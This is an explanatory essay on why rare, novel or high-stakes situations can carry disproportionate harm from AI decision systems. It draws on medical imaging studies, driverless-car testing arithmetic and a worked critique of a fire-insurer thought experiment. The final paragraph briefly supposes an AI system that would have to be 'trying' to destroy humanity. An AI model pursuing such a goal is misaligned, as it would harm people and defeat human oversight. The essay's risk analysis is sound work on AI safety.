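# Why rare situations carry disproportionate risk in consequential AI decisions

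## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

An AI system that makes consequential decisions, such as steering a car or reading an X-ray, is usually summarized by a single score, the share of its decisions that are right. This score counts every decision equally, but some mistakes can do more harm than others. A system can be right almost always and still do most of its damage in a small share of situations, if it handles those situations badly and mistakes in them are very harmful. Engineers of driverless cars discuss this possibility as "edge cases" and "the long tail", and AI safety researchers call it "tail risk". The reasoning is much older than AI. Insurers and dam designers have always had to plan for events that don't happen in most years.

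Stated this way, the claim is conditional. Hardly anyone disputes it, but people disagree about how often the condition holds and for which systems.

### Rare, novel, unlikely and costly

Writers on the subject often confuse rare situations with novel ones. A rare situation is a kind of circumstance that makes up a small share of the decisions a system faces, while a novel situation is one that the system's training data lacks or covers only thinly. A situation can be either one without being the other. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it, however common it may be on the road. High-visibility vests are common, for example, but a car will have little experience of them if its developers kept it away from construction zones. A combination of familiar things can also be novel. Any decent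 dataset includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign calls for different driving from a construction worker holding a sign that will shortly flip to "slow". A situation can also be rare without being novel. Few people who open a chatbot are having a stroke, but medical writing describes strokes at length, so a language model has had plenty to learn from.

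A rare outcome can come from a common situation. A driver who glances at a phone on a familiar road nearly always gets home, but occasionally kills someone. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines tail risk by an event's low probability and large consequences, and does not require the circumstances to be unusual.

The stakes of a situation are how much worse a wrong decision would be than a right one. They can be high even when the situation is neither rare nor novel, as they are for an anaesthetist in a common operation.

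The distinctions matter because a careless definition can make the claim true automatically. Koopman writes that any mistake by a driverless car, unless caused by an equipment defect, means "by definition" that the car has met an edge case. That rule works well enough for an engineer deciding what to train on next, but it provides no evidence about where harm falls, because it counts every such mistake as an edge case. Defining rarity too narrowly causes the same problem, since any crash is unique if described in enough detail (wet leaves, a red van, low sun). A fair test has to fix the categories before anyone looks at the errors.

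### Expected harm

Expected harm is a sum over kinds of situation. For each kind, take its frequency p (the share of decisions that fall in it), the system's error rate e there, and the cost c of an error. Multiply the three, and add up the products:

H = p₁e₁c₁ + p₂e₂c₂ + p₃e₃c₃ + …

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a related but looser formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, in which the multiplication sign only shows that the factors interact. The sum above is narrower and uses numerical values. The following example applies it to an invented system that faces two kinds of decision.

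| | Routine | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 20% |
| Cost of an error | 1 | 1,000 |
| Errors per million decisions | 999 | 200 |
| Harm per million decisions | 999 | 200,000 |

The system makes 1,199 errors in a million decisions, so it is 99.88% accurate. The rare decisions account for 200,000 of the 200,999 units of harm, or about 99.5%.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would work on the wrong problem. Removing every routine error would raise accuracy to 99.98% but reduce the harm by only half a percent. Halving the error rate in the rare cases would raise accuracy by just a hundredth of a percentage point but cut the harm nearly in half. Engineers sometimes measure reliability in "nines", where 90% success is one nine and 99.99% is four. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this scale for AI. The invented system has about 2.9 nines overall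 and 0.7 in its rare situations.

The result in this example depends largely on the assumption that a rare error does 1,000 times as much harm as a routine one. If both did equal harm, the rare cases would account for 200 of 1,199 units of harm, about 17%. They account for more harm than the routine cases once a rare error is about five times as harmful, because 200 rare errors at five units each add up to 1,000 units, compared with 999 from the routine errors.

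More generally, rare situations carry most of the harm when the ratio of their error rate to the routine one, multiplied by the ratio of harm per mistake, exceeds the odds against meeting such a situation. In the example, the odds are 999 to 1 and the error rate is 200 times higher, so a mistake in the rare situation would have to do more than about five times as much harm as a routine one. If the system erred equally often everywhere, the mistake would have to do more than 999 times as much harm. If the rare situation came up once in a million decisions and the error rate were still 200 times higher, the threshold would be about 5,000 times.

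It is much easier to show that rare situations carry a disproportionate share of the harm than that they carry most of it. If all errors are equally harmful, 0.1% of the decisions produce 17% of the harm, which is far more than their share of decisions but still a small minority. Disproportion alone doesn't justify conclusions that require a majority, such as that developers should neglect ordinary errors.

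Rare situations can also add up to a large total risk in two ways: one may contribute an enormous amount, or a great many may each contribute a little. Forest fires follow the first pattern, since a handful of the largest can account for much of the area burned in a decade. Koopman expects the second pattern on the road, with a "heavy tail" of situations that are each unlikely, and so probably absent from the training data, but whose combined risk is too large to ignore. A thousand different situations that each arise once in a million decisions have the same total frequency as the rare column in the table, but they are much harder to repair because no single fix covers them all.

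### What a low average leaves open

Developers seldom know the error rate for each kind of situation. They have an average, which limits the error rate in any one situation less than one might hope. Suppose the loss on any decision ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as bad as possible), and the average loss is d. A situation of frequency p contributes p times its own loss to that average. Since every other situation contributes zero or more, p times that loss is at most d, so the loss in that situation is at most d/p.

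This limit is useful for common situations. If the average loss is 0.01, the loss in a situation that makes up a tenth of the data is at most 0.1. For a situation that makes up one fiftieth, the limit rises to 0.5. Once p is smaller than d, the quotient d/p exceeds 1, and the limit rules nothing out because no loss can exceed 1. This is narrowly the case for the invented system, where d is about 0.0012 and p is 0.001. The system could fail on all thousand rare decisions in each million, make 199 errors elsewhere, and still be 99.88% accurate.

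Medical imaging researchers now routinely report both quantities. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an average risk and a worst-group risk for a loss between 0 and 1, and compares several training methods on both. On a collection of skin-lesion photographs, one established method for protecting weak groups reached 68.7% accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion, and 26.8% in its worst group. The groups were ordinary ones, defined by age, sex and body part. The worst-group measure also excludes groups below a minimum size, because nobody can estimate their error, so even this measure omits the rarest situations.

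The same inequality is central to a dispute in learning theory. Many proofs that a learner will learn to predict or act well assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the models the learner can represent. No neural network can represent the whole world exactly, so the assumption is false for every real system. Its defenders usually reply that it is nearly true. They argue that because large networks reach very low loss on unseen data, some setting of their parameters must be close to the truth. The learning problem would then be *approximately realizable*, and theorems about exact models should hold roughly for close ones.

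A low average loss shows only that a model is close to correct in the situations that make up most of the data. A model of a chemical plant might predict everything correctly except during runaway reactions, which occupy one hour in 100,000. If the loss for each hour is between 0 and 1, the model's average loss is at most 0.00001, which looks excellent. But a controller that relies on the model will have no reliable predictions during runaway reactions, when its choices matter most.

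The limit d/p is a worst case. A network uses the same parameters in every situation, and much of what it learns from common situations probably carries over to rare ones, so its actual error in a rare situation will often be far below the limit. But the evidence for this has to come from tests in rare situations, not from a low average error.

One could instead measure closeness by stake-weighted loss, which counts each error in proportion to the harm it causes. A low stake-weighted loss does limit harm, since it is the expected harm H from the formula above. But someone has to supply the weights and find enough examples of the rare situations to estimate the loss. The plain average is good enough only in what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where no small group of decisions matters much.

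Frequencies also change. The limit d/p uses the situation's frequency p in the data on which the developer measured d. If its frequency in use is q, its contribution to the loss can reach q times d/p. If the situation becomes a hundred times more common, the loss from it can grow a hundredfold with no change in the system. This is one reason people worry about distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use, even when the original test scores were excellent.

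### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known measured example is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a network that checked chest X-rays for fourteen conditions. One was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. Patients with a drain are already being treated and are mostly out of danger, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

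The team then labelled the test cases by hand and scored those with and without a drain separately. They used the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.87 on collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 on those with a drain and 0.77 on those without. A drain is easy to see and usually went with the diagnosis in these images, so the network could do well by finding drains. The team calls the general problem hidden stratification, in which a single label covers several medically different groups and the average score hides poor performance on one of them.

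The error rate and the stakes clearly rose together here, but whether the situation was rare is less clear. In the radiologist's labels, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) uses later labels by non-experts for the same collection, in which 1,692 of 2,665 positive test images, or 63%, had drains. Untreated patients were therefore about 20% to 37% of the collapsed-lung cases, a minority that any hospital would see constantly. They were rarer among all the images the network had to read, making up just under 4% of the test set (973 of 25,596) by the later labels.

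Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report more direct evidence on rarity, and it is mixed. A network for hip fractures caught 98.1% of them overall but only 91.1% of fractures through the neck of the femur, which made up 13% of the cases. These figures imply that about seven of the dozen or so missed fractures came from that group. Yet the network caught 95.7% of an even rarer type, at 5% of the cases, and the team did not find this significantly worse than the overall rate. In a collection of limb X-rays, the pattern was reversed. Images that showed metal hardware were only 11% of the abnormal ones and the easiest to classify, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease was the most common of the subgroups scored, at 43%, and the hardest, at 0.76. The team adds that this weakness hardly matters to patients, because degenerative disease is seldom an urgent finding. In the chest X-rays,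 by contrast, the rare cases were also the harder and more serious ones.

### Medical AI in 2025 and 2026

The drain problem persists in newer networks. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. With a simple classifier on top of the frozen network, one model detected 96.7% of the smallest quarter of collapsed lungs when a chest drain was present, but all eight did no better than random guessing when there was no drain. Further training of the whole network brought that model to 72.0% on the images without a drain and another to 58.6%.

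Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found a gap in the same direction in five of six models that had learned from X-rays paired with written reports. The sixth performed close to chance overall. For one of the five, MedCLIP, Pedersen and colleagues later trained their own classifier on its internal features and measured a much smaller difference, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also reported that three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one. A more basic obstacle in their work on a second collection was the small number of cases. Only 82 of its 21,770 test images showed a collapsed lung, and just four of those came from one of the two makes of scanner, far too few to measure the network's performance on that make.

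The gap can be narrowed once someone has noticed it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) let clinicians direct an AI coding agent that builds image classifiers. One clinician named chest drains as a likely false cue. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to balance the training data, and penalized the classifier for encoding the presence of a drain. On images without drains, the AUC rose in all five test groups, from 0.701 to 0.898 in one and from 0.873 to 0.963 in another. At its default setting, the finished model still missed about a third of the collapsed lungs in these images. The repair also began with a person who knew what to look for, seven years after the problem became famous, so it offers no help for a hidden group that nobody has identified.

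*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports how OpenAI's consumer health tool responded to many variants of 60 written cases, classified in advance by urgency. On cases with one right answer, the tool did best in the middle of the range, with 93% correct for patients who should see a doctor within weeks. For emergencies, 33 of 64 responses recommended an appointment within a day or two when the patient belonged in an emergency department. This result supports the claim less strongly than it seems to, because it rests on two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and the asthma attack produced 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool under-rated the urgency in none of 128 responses. Those four emergencies are rare, but textbooks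 cover them prominently. The tool failed on cases where the danger lay in how the illness was developing, and how common each condition is would not have predicted which cases those were.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 support different conclusions. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing problems, a third of them high-risk. Of the 29 major safety errors, 22 were on high-risk questions. The researchers chose to make the thirds equal, so the raw share shows little about ordinary use, but the harm formula can adjust for that. Major errors were about six times as frequent on high-risk questions as on the others. If one in a hundred questions people ask were high-risk (a guess, for illustration), those questions would produce about 6%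 of the major errors. These errors would cause most of the harm only if each did about 16 times as much harm as a major error elsewhere. A factor of 16 is easy to believe when the likely error is to keep someone with respiratory failure at home, though nobody has measured it.

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, found nearly the opposite. Six models sent between 93% and 100% of urological emergencies to the emergency department, and four missed none. Most of their errors were in choosing between a routine clinic visit and staying at home, where less is at stake. Even so, two urologists judged 28 of the 900 responses dangerous. Cai, Bi and colleagues suggest that conditions such as testicular torsion are easy to recognize because their symptoms are obvious and distinctive. A 2026 evaluation of a commercial product, *Default-threshold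 operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, is consistent with that explanation. The product did best on conspicuous findings, such as collapsed lungs, and worse on subtle or diffuse ones. In the medical evidence, the obviousness of a danger predicts errors at least as well as its rarity.

### Should one expect the costly situations to be rare?

There are decent general reasons to think that rare situations carry disproportionate risk. People act on the dangers they meet often. A junction with a crash every week gets a traffic light, and a drug interaction that pharmacists see daily gets a software warning. After decades of this, the remaining hazards are largely those nobody met often enough to fix. Emergencies are also rare almost by necessity, since a patient or a power grid that spent most of its time in crisis would not last long. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues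 appeal to the medical truism that serious disease is less common than mild disease. Decisions also differ enormously in size, and the largest often come only once. A company answers customers' messages all day but moves its entire database to a new system perhaps twice in a decade. When a decision is a one-off, neither the machine nor its overseers have an earlier attempt to learn from.

For the claim to hold, errors in these situations must be frequent as well as serious. The argument is that a system tends to handle a situation worse when it has seen few examples of it, but there are many exceptions, such as the limb X-rays with metal hardware.

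There are about equally good reasons to doubt the claim. Most rare situations are harmless. A driverless car may never have encountered a man on stilts, but in nearly every case it only needs to treat him as a pedestrian. Nobody files a report when it does, and people remember the rare situations that ended badly, so memory is a poor guide to how rare situations usually end. A great deal of severe harm also happens in ordinary conditions. Most fatal road crashes happen in clear weather, and speed and alcohol are among the most common contributing factors. In the formula, a modest error rate in a common, moderately dangerous situation can easily add more risk than a very high error rate in a situation that almost never arises.

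People also prepare for rare dangers when those dangers are famous. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never have, and anaphylaxis appears far more often in chatbots' training text than in their users' messages. The argument that frequent hazards disappear is strongest for mature technologies, because people have had time to fix them. A new AI product may still make many common errors, in which case its headline accuracy figure is a better guide to its risk than the claim suggests.

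### Events that have not happened yet

The general arguments do not settle the question, so it has to be answered by counting, which is difficult when events are rare. Two calculations help with this.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the invented system above, a serious error occurs once in 5,000 decisions. A test of 1,000 random decisions has only an 18% chance of including one, so the system would usually pass without making any. Over a million decisions in use, it would make about 200.

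If n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is the value of p at which that result would have had only a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that serious errors occur less than once in 5,000 decisions therefore requires about 15,000 randomly chosen decisions without one.

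Koopman illustrates how little even a large sample can reveal with the example of estimating the payoffs of the American Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. Each ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize, so the sample has roughly one chance in 300 of containing a grand prize. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the chance of winning, which is correct but nearly 900 times the true chance. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before an absence of deaths is meaningful evidence of safety.

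Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. ChatGPT Health had no failures in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, but those responses were variations on four illnesses. Treating them as 128 independent trials would put the failure rate below 3/128, or 2.4%. For predicting how the tool will do on a fifth illness, the number of independent trials is closer to four, and with four clean trials the exact calculation allows a failure rate of up to 53%.

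## Two test fleets and a fire insurer: can rare failures be fixed one at a time?

Engineers have improved aircraft and software for decades by running the system, waiting for something to go wrong and repairing the cause. Two thought experiments, one about test cars and one about an insurance company, suggest that this method stops working when failures are rare and varied enough. The test-car example holds up when checked, but the insurance example fails with its original numbers and works only when they are changed.

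### Two fleets with the same record

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk to a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagined two outcomes of a billion-mile road test. In both, a fleet of driverless cars meets an unsafe surprise about once every million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

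Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Over that distance, each fleet meets about 1,000 surprises. The first fleet sees each of its kinds of surprise about ten times, and the chance that it misses even one kind is only about half a percent. If the engineers fix every kind they have seen, almost no surprises remain. The second fleet sees about 1,000 of its 100,000 kinds, nearly all of them once. Fixing those removes 1% of the surprises, which raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

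More driving would eventually help the second fleet. Suppose the goal is to remove 99% of surprises, leaving one every 100 million miles. The first fleet would reach that goal after about 460 million miles and the second after about 460 billion. No test programme could drive 460 billion miles, which is roughly the distance all Americans together drive in two months.

In some respects this arithmetic understates the engineers' task. It assumes that they fix each problem completely the first time they see it, without breaking anything else. Koopman has since pointed out that extra training does not always fix a known problem, and Waymo's cars kept mishandling school buses after a school district tried to help train them. The arithmetic also assumes a fixed list of surprises, but new ones keep appearing on real roads.

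It is too harsh in another respect, because it assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and one repair handles a whole family. Each family then turns up once every 100 million miles, and the second fleet is in the same position as the first. The difficulty of fixing the failures depends on the number of separate repairs the engineers have to make, which may be far smaller than the number of situations that differ in some way.

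Koopman did not claim to know which fleet the real world resembles. One of his slides is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and his abstract for a position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says only that a heavy tail of surprises "could" put acceptable safety beyond the reach of a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. He concluded that a car must also cope with situations nobody foresaw, and must be able to detect that it is in one. Part of his answer in the NASA talk was a simple "checker" program that watches the main software and takes over whenever the car leaves a region its designers have defined as safe. The checker can do this without identifying why the car left, but it still needs data on the car's position and surroundings, and Koopman considered perception the hardest part to assure.

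### Telling the fleets apart

Before any repairs, the two fleets have the same number of surprises per mile, but we can tell them apart with a log that records the kind of each surprise. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next item will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of items seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) applies the rule to machine learning.

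After 100 million miles, each of Koopman's fleets would have logged about 100 surprises. The first fleet would have met about 63 kinds, 37 of them only once, so the rule gives a 37% chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, which is correct. In the second fleet, nearly all 100 surprises would be of kinds met only once, so the estimate would be close to 100%. A tenth of the original test would therefore be enough to tell the two fleets apart.

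Someone still has to decide what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues used recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings fell into kinds with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, but hardly any other result was possible with so few admissions and so many codes. A useful definition would count two surprises as one kind if the same fix would have prevented both.

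*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a rule for when to stop testing. After each test session, the developer recomputes an upper bound on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. They can check the bound as often as they like and stop once it is low enough. Li and colleagues show that any useful bound has to depend on the test results as well as the number of tests, because however many tests are run, the tail of rare failures could be heavy enough to leave almost every failure unseen.

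They tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures an automated process had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10% per session. Since at most 21% of the sessions contained any failure, this showed only that the risk from unknown failures had roughly halved. The calculation also gives every failure equal weight, so a harmless new bug counts as much as a deleted database.

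In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman recommends a simpler measure, tracking how often new kinds of surprise turn up. If a fleet goes a million miles without one, he writes, further driving is probably not worthwhile, but the engineers may not have found them all. He describes a test car whose software estimated an animal's distance by assuming its feet were on the ground. This worked until the car went to Australia and encountered kangaroos, a problem that driving elsewhere would not have revealed.

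All these estimates assume that surprises arrive independently. An earlier paper by Koopman and two colleagues, excerpted on the same site, lists several that do not, including blizzards, Halloween costumes and the change to daylight saving time. These can affect many cars before anyone can issue a fix. They also distort the Good–Turing estimate. If a blizzard confuses fifty cars in one afternoon, the log gains fifty surprises of one kind, and the estimate falls even though the engineers have learned about only one new problem.

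### How slowly data covers a heavy tail

Koopman gave every kind of surprise the same frequency to keep the arithmetic simple. Real situations probably range from fairly common to almost unheard of. A standard model is a power law, or Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to i^−s. The exponent s must be greater than 1, and the closer it is to 1, the heavier the tail.

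As before, a kind with frequency pᵢ has a chance of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ of not appearing in n encounters. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind, or the unseen share, is therefore

U(n) = p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + p₃(1 − p₃)ⁿ + …

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, showed that under Zipf's law this share falls roughly as n^(−(s−1)/s). To see roughly why, suppose s is 1.25. After n encounters, most kinds with a frequency above 1/n have appeared and most rarer ones have not. The boundary lies near kind number n^0.8, because (n^0.8)^−1.25 is 1/n. The combined frequency of all kinds beyond number i is roughly proportional to i^−0.25, and replacing i with n^0.8 gives n^−0.2.

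Halving the unseen share therefore takes 32 (2⁵) times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as much. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, proves the same result and supplies the constant. With s at 1.25, his formula gives an unseen share of about 27% after a thousand encounters, 7% after a million and 1.7% after a billion. He reports that researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently found the same exponent.

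Novikov also shows that when surprises are all equally frequent, each further batch of data removes the same fraction of those that remain. Koopman's second fleet would halve its surprises about every 69 billion miles. Under the power law, by contrast, each halving takes 32 times as much driving as the fleet had already done.

Both proofs describe a learner that only memorizes. It handles a situation correctly if it has seen that kind before, and fails otherwise. Neural networks also generalize, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a rare case is not always difficult, even if the developers never saw it. A network's error rate can therefore be well below the unseen share.

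It is less clear whether generalization also changes the exponent. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies networks trained on artificial data with a layered structure, somewhat like the grammar of a sentence. When the networks classified examples, their error eventually fell with the same exponent as a memorizer's, after a long initial phase that depended on the structure of the data. When they predicted the next symbol in a sequence, the frequencies of the features did not affect the long-run rate of improvement. So a heavy tail can slow down a learner that generalizes, but does not always.

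A more pessimistic calculation comes from Mobileye, which develops driving systems and has an interest in promoting its alternative to mass data collection. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyse a small network that spends 90% of its training on one common kind of example, for which two answers are equally correct. The rest of the training examples follow Zipf's law. The network's progress on a rare kind of example is proportional to the number of times it appears, but the ambiguous common examples shift the network's parameters randomly, and this noise grows with the square root of the length of training. For progress to exceed the noise on a kind of example with frequency p, the length of training must be proportional to 1/p², compared with 1/p for a memorizer. This halves the exponent at which error falls as data grows, and so squares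 the amount of data required.

| Exponent s | Unseen share falls as | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to halve the error in Mobileye's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^−0.67 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 | n^−0.5 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | n^−0.33 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | n^−0.2 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that when s is 1.25, their exponent is 0.1, close to the figure they quote for large language models. At that rate, reducing an error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The agreement is weak evidence, because they did not measure s on driving data, and another value would have given another exponent. The labels of their rare examples can also be arbitrary. The network then cannot work out one label from another, so it cannot generalize, as in Hutter's model. The table shows how much the results depend on s, but neither Mobileye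 nor Hutter estimates it for roads.

Mobileye instead tries to repair whole families of failures at once. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes an AI agent called Meteor that examines a driving model's mistakes and proposes a common cause in words. In one example, the model tends to overlook pedestrians when something hides their head or legs. The agent searches millions of hours of video for similar scenes, generates artificial ones if there are too few, and checks whether the model fails on those as well. If it does, the scenes become training data. This is a sensible response to Koopman's second fleet, since the aim is to group 100,000 kinds of surprise into far fewer families. The paper gives many examples of what the agent finds, but no error rates from before and after the repairs.

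### The fire insurer

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further than Koopman, arguing in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that fixing problems as they come up cannot deal with a long tail at all. He imagines a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. About once a year it faces claims of around $5 million, and about once a decade claims of around $25 million. In general, claims of N million dollars come about every N^1.5 months. Wentworth says the company's expected monthly profit is negative infinity.

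After each big fire, the company then finds a way to stop that sort of fire from happening again. Large and small fires have different causes, so preventing the fires that happen every year does nothing about those that happen once every ten or hundred years. Within a few decades the company has eliminated 95% of fires, but according to Wentworth its expected profit is still negative infinity. He adds that the company may even be worse off, because the medium-sized fires had served as warnings.

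His numbers do not support this. Suppose that claims of at least N million dollars come every N^1.5 months on average, and that claims are never below $1 million. The chance that a given month's claims reach N million is then N^−1.5. The integral of N^−1.5 from 1 to infinity is 2, so expected claims are $1 million plus $2 million, or $3 million a month. The company's expected loss is therefore finite, at half a million dollars a month. If it fixes problems as they arise until it has prevented every fire up to $25 million, expected claims fall to $0.6 million a month and it makes a monthly profit of $1.9 million.

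Wentworth correctly states that for the loss to be infinite, the probability density of claims must fall no faster than N^−2. But with his return periods it falls as N^−2.5, so he seems to have used the exponent of the return period instead of the exponent of the density. His conclusion requires a heavier tail, such as one where claims of at least N million come every N months.

Several commenters also objected to the infinity because an insurer's losses have a limit. One suggested $10 billion, the cost if every building the company covers burned down. Another noted that claims could follow a power law perfectly in all the available data and still stop at the policy limits. With losses capped at $10 billion, the two versions of the example give the following results.

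| | Claims of $N million or more every N^1.5 months | Claims of $N million or more every N months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly claims, no cap | $3.0 million | Infinite |
| Expected monthly claims, $10 billion cap | $3.0 million | $10.2 million |
| Share of fires of $25 million or less | 99.2% | 96% |
| Expected monthly claims after preventing them | $0.6 million | $7.0 million |
| Expected monthly profit after preventing them | $1.9 million | −$4.5 million |

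The cap makes almost no difference to Wentworth's own version, because the expected loss was already finite. In the heavier-tailed version, the cap makes the expected loss finite, but his practical conclusion still holds. The company prevents 96% of its fires but reduces its expected claims by less than a third, and it still loses money. Whether repairs work depends on how heavy the tail is over the range of losses that can actually happen, not on whether the expected loss is infinite.

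In Wentworth's own version, the remaining fires make up 0.8% of the original number but account for 20% of the original losses. The other 80% of losses came from fires that the company could learn from.

Another commenter questioned the idea that preventing medium-sized fires removes a warning, and asked how small fires could be a warning about supervolcanoes, which are unrelated to them. The objection is fair, because Wentworth's argument requires large and small fires to have separate causes. Otherwise, preventing the small ones would help with the large ones. But if the causes are separate, the small fires were not much of a warning and at most reminded the company that fires happen.

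### A trillion places for a fault to hide

Wentworth accepted that losses usually have a limit, and said the second half of his post was his answer. That half drops the gigantic single loss and argues, much as Koopman does, that the trouble comes from a vast number of unrelated rare cases. His example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, in which any six can interact to cause a problem. He counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible places for a problem. (That figure counts each set of six many times, in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets, which is still far too many to inspect.) If 30% of the car's failures are of this sort, engineers could spend millions of hours on repairs without noticeably reducing their number.

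They could still repair the other 70%, and failures would then happen about a third as often as before. After that large improvement, the failure rate would barely fall for a long time. If the product was already close to good enough, the first improvement might be sufficient.

One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures does not make them likely, and that a car that is safe on 99% of trips tends to fail for simple reasons, such as software mistaking a woman walking with a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth answered that engineers who still have problems like that have not yet reached the long tail. He said human drivers have a backup rule of not hitting things, which works even when they can't identify the object. This rule resembles Koopman's checker and covers an enormous number of cases without anyone listing them.

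The two also disagreed about what the history of software shows. Wentworth thought that hardly anyone produces highly reliable software by fixing a buggy program until the problems stop, and that such software needs exhaustive tests and sometimes mathematical proofs. The commenter said that the big technology companies had used exactly this kind of gradual repair, with great success. Wentworth agreed, but said that their products are full of bugs, and that they would have gone out of business years ago if even one bug in a hundred had killed somebody. The example therefore supports gradual repair where failures do little harm, but doesn't show whether it works where they do serious harm.

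Rare failures in trading software can be expensive. Wentworth describes how in August 2012 someone at Knight Capital, then a leading high-frequency trading firm, accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real stock market. The firm took about 45 minutes to fix the problem, and by then it had lost too much money to survive as an independent company, so it had no second chance to apply the lesson. Ordinary testing would not have caught the mistake, because it lay in how the firm installed the software.

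### Thresholds and generalization

A commenter proposed a different model, in which a product becomes valuable once its failure rate drops below some threshold. For example, a product that fails 0.1% of the time might win 1% of its potential market. At 0.01% it might win half, and at 0.001% nearly all. "The value is in the long tail" would then mean only that the threshold is very low and takes more work to reach than people expect. In some fields, ordinary testing could still be enough to reach it. Wentworth agreed and said the commenter had put it better than he had.

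This is a considerable concession, because the post had said that iterative improvement cannot unlock most of the value. It also fits Koopman's current view that developers never needed to catch every edge case, only enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. Developers can get Koopman's first fleet below almost any risk threshold by fixing the problems it encounters, but they can do this for the second only if it starts close to the threshold or if their fixes cover whole families of surprises.

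Wentworth cared about low thresholds because rare problems can keep automation from saving much labour. In an earlier post on the economic value of automation, he gave the example of a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred. Such a car still needs a driver on every trip, so it saves very little labour. He had seen the same problem at a mortgage company that tried to automate its approvals. The easy 90% of the conditions were manageable, but most applications had some oddity, such as alimony income or a former spouse on the title. Although each oddity was uncommon, together they meant that most applications needed a person.

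When the discussion turned to AI systems capable of catastrophe, the commenter expected AI systems to make stupid mistakes, some perhaps fatal, but thought a mistake was very unlikely to destroy humanity. A system would have to be trying to do that, and it would have to generalize extremely well, because it would have no earlier catastrophe of that kind to learn from. The commenter argued that a system that generalizes so well should also cope with rare situations, or at least learn from them as they arise, just as a person given a new job usually does it without many mistakes or knows when to ask.

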